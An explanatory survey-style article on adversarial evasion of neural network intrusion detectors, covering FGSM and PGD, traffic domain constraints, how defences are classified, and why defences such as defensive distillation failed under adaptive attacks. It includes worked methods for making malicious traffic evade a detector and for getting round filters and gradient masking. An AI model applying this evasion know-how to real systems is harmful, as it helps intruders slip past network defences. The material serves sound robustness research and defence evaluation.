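# Architecture-reinforcing defences and adversarial training for neural network intrusion detection

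## How does a neural intrusion detector work, and how can traffic evade it?

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when some of it looks like an attack, such as a flood of packets meant to knock a server offline or a program guessing passwords. Traditional systems compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns taken from attacks that somebody has already analysed. Signatures cause few false alarms, but they must be updated as attackers change their methods, and they miss attacks that nobody has seen before. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) attributes the move to machine learning largely to the work of keeping signatures up to date. Many newer systems contain a detector, which is a neural network that has learned from examples to label traffic as benign or malicious.

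An attacker can sometimes get malicious traffic labelled benign by altering it slightly in ways that exploit what the detector has learned. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training defends against this by generating adversarial examples and training the detector on them. Architecture-reinforcing defences instead change the model or the parts around it, for instance by using fewer layers, several models or a filter in front of the detector. Whether these defences hold up depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to alter in a test, which depends on what the detector takes as its input.

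### From packets to a score

A detector can work on packet headers, raw packet contents or flows (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024, *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion*). A flow is one network conversation, summarised as a row of measured features such as duration, packet count and mean packet size.

In an invented example, a machine sends a flow of 1,560 packets to a server over 12 seconds, and the packets average 440 bytes. An extraction program computes three features from the captured packets: 130 packets per second, 440 bytes per packet and a duration of 12 seconds. These features have very different scales, so a second step standardises them by subtracting each feature's average over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. If the averages are 100 packets per second, 500 bytes and 10 seconds, and the standard deviations are 50,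 300 and 5, the flow becomes x = (0.6, −0.2, 0.4). Its packet rate is 0.6 standard deviations above average, its packets are slightly smaller than average, and it lasts a little longer than average.

The simplest detector for such a row is logistic regression, in effect a neural network with no hidden layers. It multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. With weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −0.5, the total, known as the logit, is

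2(0.6) − 1(−0.2) + 0.5(0.4) − 0.5 = 1.1

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit into a probability. Here σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the detector rates the flow 75% likely to be malicious. With a cut-off at 50%, which corresponds to a logit of zero, it raises an alarm.

A full neural detector puts hidden layers between the features and the logit. Each layer computes many weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function to them, so the effect of packet rate, for example, can depend on duration. A detector that distinguishes several kinds of attack has one logit per class and converts these logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

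*Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (Clements, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examines Kitsune, a lightweight system designed for network switches that serve Internet-of-Things devices. Kitsune follows the same steps with more components. Its feature extractor computes over 100 statistics about each packet and the current state of its channel. Another component sorts the statistics into clusters and passes each cluster to an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoders train only on traffic presumed normal, so they rebuild normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. A final autoencoder combines their errors into one score, and Kitsune raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (benign traffic flagged as malicious) but increases false negatives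 (attacks that pass).

The feature extraction step matters because different tools can produce different values for the same feature from the same packets, as *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) points out. A detector is therefore partly a model of the tool that extracted its input features.

### What the attacker knows and may change

An evasion attack alters the traffic sent to a detector that has already been trained, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training data. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's internals but in many versions can query it and see its answers. White-box access to somebody else's intrusion detector is hard to get, and researchers mostly assume it to test the worst case.

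An attacker without access to the target model can still build a substitute, craft adversarial examples against it, and send them to the target. An example transfers if it also fools a model other than the one it was built on. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) measured transfer by splitting the training data of NSL-KDD, a standard intrusion dataset, into five parts and training a separate model on each. It also tested the examples on other kinds of classifier, such as decision trees. In the best cases for the attacker, 93% of the examples from one of the paper's two attacks transferred, and 100% from the other. Keeping the model secret therefore protects it less than one might expect, at least when the attacker can get similar training data.

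The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change to the features that a test allows. In the most common version, ε caps the change to each feature separately, and the attack may change every feature by that much at once. This convention comes from image recognition, where a small change to every pixel is invisible to a person. That reason doesn't apply to flow records, which people don't view as images, and Sheatsley and colleagues argue for counting how many features change instead.

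The meaning of ε also depends on how the features are scaled, so two experiments with the same ε can test very different attackers. An ε of 0.4 is 0.4 standard deviations on standardised features, but 40% of the entire range on features scaled to between 0 and 1.

### The fast gradient sign method and its iterative forms

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. A white-box attacker can use the same calculus in reverse, keeping the parameters still and changing the input to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does this in a single step:

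x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its true label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the loss changes as each feature increases. The sign function keeps each entry's sign and drops its size, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss.

With ε = 0.4, the attack shifts each feature of the example flow by 0.4. The true label is malicious, so lowering the logit raises the loss, and each feature moves in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. Packet rate drops from 0.6 to 0.2, packet size rises from −0.2 to 0.2, and duration drops from 0.4 to 0. The new logit is 2(0.2) − 1(0.2) + 0.5(0) − 0.5 = −0.3, which gives a 43% probability that the flow is malicious, so the detector now classifies it as benign.

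The logit fell by 1.4, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.4 × 3.5). Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. With n features and an average absolute weight of m, the attack shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of features even though no feature moves by more than ε, so a model with many inputs can fail under changes that look negligible individually. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other change within the budget does more damage. On a logistic model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, an ε of 0.25 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1) raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

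In a network with hidden layers, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the direction of one large step can stop being useful partway. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) proposed the basic iterative method (BIM), a straightforward extension that takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and brings any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit.

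Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way but starts from a random point inside the allowed region, and testers often run it from several starting points. "Projected" refers to pulling the input back into that region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This result is largely why PGD became a standard test, although the evidence came from images, where any small change to a pixel still leaves a valid picture. On the three-feature detector, the gradient's signs never change, so all three methods end at the same point given enough steps, and the iterations add nothing.

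### Traffic has to remain traffic

Suppose the example flow belongs to a flood attack, which works only if the packets keep arriving at 130 per second. The attacker can still enlarge the packets and shorten the flow, but the packet rate has to stay at 0.6. The same budget then lowers the logit only to 2(0.6) − 1(0.2) + 0.5(0) − 0.5 = 0.5, an attack probability of 62%, so the detector still catches the flow.

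| Version of the flow | Packet rate | Mean packet size | Duration | Logit | Probability malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 (130/s) | −0.2 (440 bytes) | 0.4 (12 s) | 1.1 | 75% |
| All features altered, ε = 0.4 | 0.2 (110/s) | 0.2 (560 bytes) | 0.0 (10 s) | −0.3 | 43% |
| Packet rate fixed, ε = 0.4 | 0.6 (130/s) | 0.2 (560 bytes) | 0.0 (10 s) | 0.5 | 62% |

If an attacker can change all three features, an ε just above 0.31 is enough to cross the cut-off. Fixing the packet rate raises the required ε to about 0.73, which makes evasion harder but still possible.

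Domain constraints are the rules that altered features must obey to describe traffic that could exist and still carry out the intrusion. Some restrict a single feature. For example, a flow either uses TCP or does not, so a value in between is meaningless. Others restrict how features can be combined. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of TCP flags, which cannot appear in a UDP flow. The attacker may also have no control over some features, such as round-trip times.

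Attacks designed for images ignore these constraints. In the 2021 experiments, researchers cut NSL-KDD to 11 features and used an algorithm to infer 5,330 constraints from it. They then attacked a white-box model using PGD in steps of 0.01. Beyond ten steps, at least 60% of the adversarial examples broke a constraint, both on NSL-KDD and on a second dataset of phishing websites, and the highest rate was 82%. Repairing the invalid examples weakened the attack, restoring up to 34% of the model's accuracy, though that figure comes from the phishing data rather than from network traffic.

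The constraints ruin attacks that ignore them, but they do much less against an attack designed to satisfy them. In the 2020 experiments, the attack respected the constraints from the start, changed about four features per flow in a typical run on NSL-KDD, and still succeeded more than 95% of the time. When the attacker controlled only five features picked at random, roughly half of the attempts worked.

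But the 95% needs a caveat too. On NSL-KDD, the attack most often set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised a count of accessed files, because flows with those values in the dataset are mostly benign. The altered record describes a possible TCP flow, but it is much less clear whether a flood aimed at a web server is still the same attack once its service is changed to chat. The 2021 paper addresses this by keeping each feature within the range already observed for its class of attack. Flood traffic, for instance, had to keep a packet rate between about 0.75 and 1.0 on a normalised scale, which is a looser version of the fixed rate in the example.

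All of these attacks work in feature space, meaning that they edit the numbers the detector reads. A real intruder works in problem space and can alter only the packets from which an extraction program later computes those numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) represents the extraction as a function φ that turns an object z into a feature row x = φ(z). A feature-space attack finds a row x′ that evades the detector. The intruder then needs packets z′ for which φ(z′) is close to x′, but φ usually has no inverse. Many packet sequences give the same row, and some rows correspond to no packets.

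Changing the packets also changes other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. In the last row of the table, the attacker pads each packet from 440 to 560 bytes and holds the rate at 130 per second. This unavoidably raises throughput from 57,200 to 72,800 bytes per second, and a detector that included throughput among its features might react to the increase. Shortening the flow to 10 seconds at that rate leaves room for only 1,300 of the original 1,560 packets, so the other 260 have to travel in another flow, which the detector scores separately.

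Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for an attack in problem space. The attacker must be able to make the change, the altered object must still function as intended, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any processing before classification. Their demonstration used Android apps, but the conditions apply to packets with little adjustment.

Experiments on intrusion detectors fall at various points between the two spaces. Clements and colleagues attacked Kitsune's neural network directly through its normalised features, and fooled it by altering as few as 1.38 features on average. They thought that an attacker who understood the extractor could craft matching traffic, but they did not build any. Their result therefore shows how fragile the network is, but is little guide to how easily an intruder could exploit it. *Adversarial Robustness Is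 Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) also works in feature space, but its attacks are much more believable. It changes only features that an attacker could control, counts how often the altered rows break arithmetic identities between flow features, and repeats the test with those identities enforced.

### The datasets and their faults

Four datasets recur in this research. NSL-KDD is a cleaned subset of data from 1999, with 41 features, many of them redundant. The Australian Centre for Cyber Security produced UNSW-NB15 as a more modern replacement, using a commercial tool to generate normal and malicious traffic. Two monitoring programs, Argus and Bro (now Zeek), then turned the captures into 49 columns, two of which are labels, according to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024). The CTU botnet captures come from the Czech Technical University in Prague.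 CSE-CIC-IDS2018, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity and Canada's Communications Security Establishment, has about 80 features and many defects.

*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) collects user reports of duplicated packets, wrongly assembled flows, incoherent timestamps and bad labels in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and its predecessor, CIC-IDS2017. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) also reports many outliers in the 2018 data. Worse, *NetSentry* (2022) found that two of the 2018 attack classes, one for password guessing and one for slow denial of service, contain only packets that open or abort a connection. A detector could score well on those classes by learning to recognise this recording error. Other researchers have since repaired both datasets, and results on the repaired versions are more reliable than results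 on the originals.

### Measuring detection and attack

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that the detector classifies correctly when nobody has altered them to evade it. It varies widely between datasets. Sheatsley and colleagues got 77% on NSL-KDD and 75% on UNSW-NB15 with ordinary neural networks in 2020, whereas *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reports over 99.5% on a repaired CSE-CIC-IDS2018 for every network trained. Accuracy also overstates a detector's performance when most traffic is benign, which is partly why it barely changed across a wide range of thresholds in the Kitsune experiments. Two other measures help: recall, the share of malicious flows that the detector catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score is their harmonic mean.

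Robust accuracy is the share of inputs classified correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that turn a correct label into a wrong one. If the attack targets every input and never corrects a mistake by accident, the two are linked:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A detector with 77% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate is right 38.5% of the time under attack.

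Papers differ, sometimes widely, in what they count as a successful evasion. elShehaby and Matrawy count any flip from the correct class to an incorrect one. With several attack classes, that can include a flood mislabelled as password guessing, which would still set off an alarm. Sheatsley and colleagues in 2020 counted only flows assigned to the class the attacker wanted, and they computed transfer only over examples that had already fooled the source model. Their 2021 paper scored examples it could not repair into valid traffic as correctly classified, a reasonable choice that raises robust accuracy.

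An attack success rate also leaves out the malicious flows that the detector misses without any attack. In one of the 2020 runs on NSL-KDD, the detector labelled 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious test flows benign before any features were altered, so the attack ran only on the other 3,884.

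## What counts as reinforcing the architecture?

Ennaji and colleagues divide defences for intrusion detectors into adversarial training and architecture reinforcing. However, they define architecture reinforcing in two different ways and arguably put some defences in the wrong category.

### Two definitions in one survey

The survey's background section lists five families of architecture-reinforcing defence:

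- Detection and rejection adds a component that looks for adversarial examples and blocks them.
- Input transformation alters every input before the detector reads it, for instance by rounding the features, in the hope of wiping out small malicious changes.
- Gradient masking makes the gradient useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary.
- Manifold projection moves an input back towards the region where ordinary data lies, which researchers call the data manifold.
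- Ensembles combine the outputs of several models.

The section that reviews published work uses a different definition, which is that the network is robust by design. A defence can meet either definition without meeting the other. For example, putting a filter in front of an existing detector counts as detection and rejection, which is one of the five families, but the detector itself is as easy to fool as before, so it isn't robust by design. If a defender instead replaces a detector that has four hidden layers with one that has a single hidden layer, because the smaller network turns out to be harder to evade, the new network might well be robust by design, but this defence fits none of the five families.

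Gradient masking is an odd member of the list because it is an effect on the attacker's calculations, whereas the other four families are things a defender can build. Rounding the inputs, adding random noise inside the network or training in an unusual way can all cause it, so knowing that a defence masks gradients doesn't reveal which part of the system the defender changed.

### Defences on the wrong side

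The survey's review lists five published defences under architecture reinforcing, and at least two of them fit the category badly. One, from Jmila and Khedher's comparative study *Adversarial machine learning for network intrusion detection*, adds Gaussian noise to the training data, which leaves the architecture unchanged.

The other is TIKI-TAKA, a framework from Zhang's thesis, *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020). It combines voting among several models, ensemble adversarial training, and detection of the repeated queries typical of a black-box attack. A defender can use these singly or together. Voting and query detection are architectural, but ensemble adversarial training is a form of adversarial training that involves several models. If a detector with all three resists an attack, the result alone can't show how much the architecture contributed.

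The opposite mistake also occurs. In 2023 Debicha and colleagues proposed a detector of adversarial examples that screens traffic before it reaches the intrusion detector, and the survey reviews it under adversarial training. It is clearly a case of detection and rejection instead, because the intrusion detector itself doesn't learn from adversarial examples. A screening component usually does, which may explain the survey's choice.

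### Gaussian noise as a borderline case

Gaussian data augmentation copies rows of the training data and adds random numbers from a normal distribution to each feature of the copies, while the labels stay the same. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposed it as a defence and discusses it alongside adversarial training as a form of data augmentation. The method's main advantage, according to the paper, is that drawing random numbers takes far less computation than crafting adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a widely used software library, adds that the method doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy.

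That independence is also the reason not to call it adversarial training. Random noise takes no account of the model, and it does much less damage than an attack of similar size. The three-feature detector from the previous section had weights of 2, −1 and 0.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 on each feature shifts its logit by a random amount whose standard deviation is

0.4 × √(2² + 1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.92

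and the shift is upward as often as downward. FGSM with an ε of 0.4 lowers the logit of a malicious flow by 1.4 every time. The gap widens as features are added. With n features whose weights all have size m, noise of standard deviation s typically shifts the logit by about sm√n, while FGSM shifts it by εmn. For 80 features, roughly the number in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and with s equal to ε, the attack moves the logit about nine times as far. A detector trained on noisy copies has therefore seen very little that resembles what a gradient attack would send it.

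So the method changes the training data without being adversarial training, which already leaves it without a home in a two-way division. Its relation to the loss function makes matters worse. On the same logistic detector, when the noise is small, the average loss over many noisy copies of a flow is approximately

J(x) + ½ s² ‖w‖² p(1 − p)

where J(x) is the loss on the original flow, ‖w‖² the sum of the squared weights (here 5.25) and p the predicted probability that the flow is malicious. For the example flow, with p at 0.75 and s at 0.2, the added term raises the loss from 0.287 to about 0.307. A defender could throw the noisy copies away, add this term to the loss and end up with nearly the same detector.

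*Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) does something similar for deep networks. It uses a formula to calculate how Gaussian noise would affect a network's output, and penalises that effect during training. This outperformed data augmentation, although the network was not trained on any noisy examples. The goal was robustness to random noise, which is weaker than robustness to an attacker, but the result shows that noisy data and a modified loss can substitute for each other. The survey is therefore consistent in counting robust loss functions as architecture too, but the label is hard to justify for either method, since neither adds or removes anything in the network.

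### The working division

A more useful test is to compare the defended system with the undefended one after training. If only the weight values differ, the defence belongs to training. If the system has different layers or inputs, more models, an additional component, or a different way of turning outputs into a label, the defence reinforces the architecture. This test does not require judging whether a network is robust by design, which has to be established by experiment.

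Architecture-reinforcing defences then come in four kinds:

- Changes inside the network include fewer layers, fewer inputs and different activation functions (the nonlinear functions that each layer applies to its sums).
- Several models share the decision, usually by voting or by averaging their probabilities.
- Components before the detector block suspicious inputs or clean them. An example from image recognition is PixelDefend, which the toolbox includes. It uses a separate neural network to move an altered picture back towards the data manifold before classification.
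- Certified prediction rules produce a label together with a proof, for some inputs, that no change below a stated size would alter it.

Gaussian data augmentation counts as a training defence, as adversarial training does. Regularised losses, which add a penalty to the usual measure of error, also count as training defences because the detector does not use the loss once it is running. If computing the penalty requires adversarial examples, the method is a form of adversarial training.

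Defensive distillation is harder to classify. The defender trains one network, records its probabilities for the training flows, and then trains a second network of the same shape on those probabilities. Where the original label was "malicious", the second network might learn from "75% malicious". This defence belongs to training because the finished network has the same layers and inputs as an ordinary one, and only its labels were different. Researchers often discuss it under gradient masking, though, which would make it architectural by the survey's list. Some people also use distillation to compress a large network into a smaller one. The reduction in size is then a change inside the network, and an experiment would need a small network trained on the original labels to separate the effect of size from the effect of the new labels.

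Noise layers add random numbers to the values passing through a network. Whether they count as reinforcing the architecture depends on when the noise is active. Noise used only during training changes only the network's weights. Noise that stays active while the detector is running is a change inside the network, or a separate component before the detector if it affects only the input. The toolbox's Gaussian noise function can also be used before the detector, because it can alter an existing sample without adding copies to a dataset. Classifying many noisy copies of a flow and returning the most common label is the basis of randomised smoothing, a certified prediction rule.

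Feature selection is a change inside the network, although one could argue that it changes the data because it removes columns from the training set. Unlike added noise, the removal persists after training. The detector has fewer inputs, so an attacker can no longer influence its decision through the missing features. Ennaji and colleagues discuss feature selection outside their review of defences, but it seems at least as architectural as several of the defences they include.

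Combinations such as TIKI-TAKA have to count under every heading that applies. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) similarly gives ensembles, adversarial training and adversarially trained ensembles separate labels in its table of earlier studies. The third label prevents readers from attributing an improvement to the number of models when it may have come from the training.

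### How other taxonomies sort the same defences

Saini and colleagues instead organise defences by whether they counter poisoning, evasion at test time or reverse engineering of the model, and by how much the attacker and defender know. This suits an operator who has a particular threat in mind. It is less helpful for comparing methods, because adversarial training and a filter in front of the detector can both counter the same evasion attack.

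*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a broader taxonomy that covers machine learning in general. It also begins with the type of attack. NIST judges that three classes of defence against evasion have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check that a network's output cannot change within a given region. Verification alone does not change a detector, but it becomes part of a certified prediction rule when the system attaches the result of the check to its label.

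| Working division | Families in the survey by Ennaji and colleagues | Treatment in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A category of its own | Resilient against evasion |
| Changes inside the network | Gradient masking, in some cases | No class of its own; attackers defeated several defences that rely on masking |
| Several models | Ensembles | Absent from the defences against evasion, but voting appears among those against poisoning |
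| Components before the detector | Detection and rejection, input transformation, manifold projection | Attackers bypassed ten detection methods |
| Certified prediction rules | None | Resilient against evasion (randomised smoothing, formal verification) |

The two taxonomies disagree most about certified rules, which the survey's five families omit and NIST counts among the best available defences. Detection looks the least promising, since NIST cites work showing that recognising adversarial examples is as difficult as building a classifier that resists them. Defensive distillation failed against an attack by Carlini and Wagner.

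NIST's judgement is probably the better guide to how much to trust a general technique, because it rests on attempts to break the defences. It is still an imperfect guide to intrusion detection, because much of the underlying research used images, which lack the domain constraints of network traffic. A filter that fails when an attacker can alter every pixel might do better when the attacker can't change most features. That possibility is worth testing on traffic, but it gives little reason to expect filters to work, given how often attacks that respected the constraints succeeded on NSL-KDD.

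The absence of ensembles from NIST's list of defences against evasion is weaker evidence, because NIST doesn't report that anyone defeated them as a class. NIST does describe a commercial phishing detector that uses an ensemble. Its models examine different aspects of a webpage's image, and it passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these uncertain cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing gradients. Under the working division, the detector has both several models and a form of rejection, and these results don't show how much each contributed.

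Even the three resilient classes have drawbacks. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing tend to lower clean accuracy, and formal verification scales poorly to large networks and supports only certain mathematical operations. Randomised smoothing also certifies only some of the inputs it classifies, and the number depends partly on the size of the change it must withstand.

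## How is a defence tested against an attacker who knows it?

Researchers often test a defence by running a standard attack such as FGSM or PGD against a detector with and without the defence. If the attack succeeds less often on the defended detector, the defence may have made adversarial examples rarer, or it may only have made them harder for that attack to find. Results from a fixed attack, one that isn't adapted to the defence, can't show which happened.

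An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence using knowledge of how it works, and it sometimes succeeds where standard attacks fail. The designer, usually another researcher, works out why the standard attacks fail and changes the attacks' objective or calculations accordingly. If good adaptive attacks fail too, that is much stronger evidence of robustness than the failure of a fixed attack, but it isn't proof, because someone may find a better attack.

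*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) classifies attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the defence. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the defence, including its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defence and how it was trained, but has neither the parameters nor the exact training data. Fixed attacks test a defence only against the zero-knowledge attacker. For intrusion detection, limited knowledge is probably the more realistic of the two adaptive cases. A vendor may describe its product's design in public while the trained model stays on the customer's network. An attacker could then train a similar system, find examples that defeat it, and hope that they transfer to the real one.

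### How a detector can hide its gradient

Suppose a vendor multiplies the logit of the three-feature detector by 100 and sells the result as a hardened version. The example flow's logit rises from 1.1 to 110, but the cut-off is still zero, so every flow gets the same label as before.

For a malicious flow with logit z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is now

(σ(z) − 1) × 100 × w

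At z = 110, σ(z) − 1 is about −1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to (0, 0, 0). The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the flow unchanged, however large ε is.

| Version of the flow | Original logit | Logit × 100 | Label from both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.1 | 110 | Malicious |
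| All features altered, ε = 0.4 | −0.3 | −30 | Benign |
| Packet rate fixed, ε = 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 | Malicious |

Any alteration that evaded the old detector also evades the new one, and the smallest ε that works is still just above 0.31. But in an experiment that used only FGSM, the attack would never succeed on this flow, which is an example of gradient masking.

An attacker can easily repair FGSM by using the logit in place of the loss, because the logit's gradient, (200, −100, 50), has the same signs as the original weights. An attacker could also build the altered flow on the old detector and transfer it. PGD has some chance of succeeding without repair because it starts from random points. If the software computes the probability before the loss, about 3% of the starting points within ε = 0.4 are near enough to the cut-off, or far enough past it, that rounding doesn't erase the gradient.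 A test with one starting point would most likely miss the evasion and make the detector look robust, while a test with 100 would probably find it.

This effect can arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two kinds of network that classify images from ballot papers. Training had made the networks so confident that they often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and the paper traces the zero gradients to floating-point rounding. A modified loss function worked around the problem. Intrusion detectors that classify over 99% of clean flows correctly may well have the same problem, since a network that fits its data that well tends to be very confident.

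### Defensive distillation

The best-known real case closely resembles the invented one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, introduced defensive distillation. The first network and the second, which learns from the first one's probabilities, both train at a high "temperature" T, which divides the logits before they become probabilities:

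probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Once training is over, the second network runs at a temperature of 1.

Papernot and colleagues tested distillation against an attack that alters a few pixels to make the network output a chosen wrong class. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. It could also shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, which they interpreted as the network becoming smoother and less sensitive to changes in its input. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped FGSM. Both attacks depend on the gradient, so they may have failed for the same reason, and the second result may not have been independent confirmation of the first.

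In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained what had happened. A network trained at a temperature of T = 100 learns to make its logits about 100 times larger, because they are divided by T. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the distilled network runs at T = 1, the logits stay that large and the gradients vanish, as they do in the three-feature detector.

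Carlini and Wagner put the division by T back into the attack's calculations and made two smaller changes. The attack then made the distilled network assign the chosen wrong class to 96.4% of the MNIST images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and altered slightly more pixels. The comparison is slightly uneven because the changes tuned the attack to the distilled network, but it shows no sign that distillation helped.

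A month later the same researchers published stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). These succeeded on every image tested from both datasets, under three measures of the size of the change. Distillation did make larger changes necessary, raising the average-case Euclidean distance between the original and altered image from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that distillation added almost no value, which is fair for the success rate but arguably a bit harsh given the CIFAR-10 distances.

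*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that in the original distillation experiments on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Growth in the logits would explain this trend just as well as real robustness would, even though a steady trend usually counts as good evidence that a treatment works. The paper also reports that dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM effective again, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A tester who has correctly diagnosed gradient masking may therefore still have to try several repaired attacks before one works.

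### Later rounds of broken defences

Some researchers responded by trying to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods from seven papers, all on images. Six performed much worse than their inventors believed, even against an attacker unaware of the defence. Against attacks tailored to each method, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

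A defence by Grosse and colleagues shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They retrained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST it flagged 98.5% of the examples from a strong attack on the unprotected network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly on the retrained network, it succeeded every time, and the average distance between the original and altered image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10 the method did poorly even against an attacker unaware of it, wrongly flagging 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of adversarial examples.

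*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) took as its case study nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference, ICLR, had accepted that year, and circumvented seven of them. The paper uses "obfuscated gradients" for a property of some defences that makes standard gradient attacks fail, and describes three types. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines them as follows:

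- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for instance because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients often come from defences that evaluate a network many times in a row, which has the same effect on the gradient as an extremely deep network.

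Adaptive tests became common in papers that proposed defences, but they were often inadequate. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from major conferences and circumvented all of them, although their designers had tried to test them adaptively. A reader therefore still has to check what the attack did, even when a paper calls its test adaptive.

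*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review that also introduces a testing tool, finds that optimistic robustness claims still fail under stronger attacks, and attributes this mainly to how researchers evaluate defences. Most of the broken defences protected image classifiers, not intrusion detectors.

### What a sound test contains

The attack's objective has to cover every component of the defended system. Gong and colleagues, whose method was also among the ten, trained a separate network to recognise adversarial examples in front of an unchanged classifier. An attack that considers only the classifier will run straight into this filter. Carlini and Wagner therefore combined the two into a single function with one extra class, "adversarial", and gave that class the score

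(Z_D + 1) × (highest logit of the classifier)

where Z_D is the filter's logit, which is positive when the filter flags the input. If the filter flags an image, the extra class gets the highest score. If it doesn't, the classifier's own label wins. An attack that makes the combined function output an ordinary wrong label has therefore fooled both networks, and it succeeded on every MNIST image, with an average distance of 2.31.

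The exact formula for the attack's objective also matters. The attack uses one constant to balance the size of the change against the objective, and no single constant works well if the objective varies by several orders of magnitude. The researchers therefore chose a nearly linear formula. They found that the most obvious objective often made a defence look much more robust than it was. For an ensemble, the objective would have to include every model and the rule that combines their answers.

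If a defence includes a step without a useful derivative, the tester needs a substitute for that derivative to compute the attack's gradient. Suppose the three-feature detector rounds each feature to the nearest 0.5 before classification. The example flow (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5), with a logit of 0.75. A tiny change to any feature usually does not change its rounded value, so the gradient through the rounding is zero. The tester can keep the rounding when computing the label but ignore it when computing the gradient. This gives the correct gradient signs, and with ε = 0.4 the attack produces the usual altered flow (0.2, 0.2, 0). The detector rounds this to (0, 0, 0), which has a logit of −0.5, and labels it benign.

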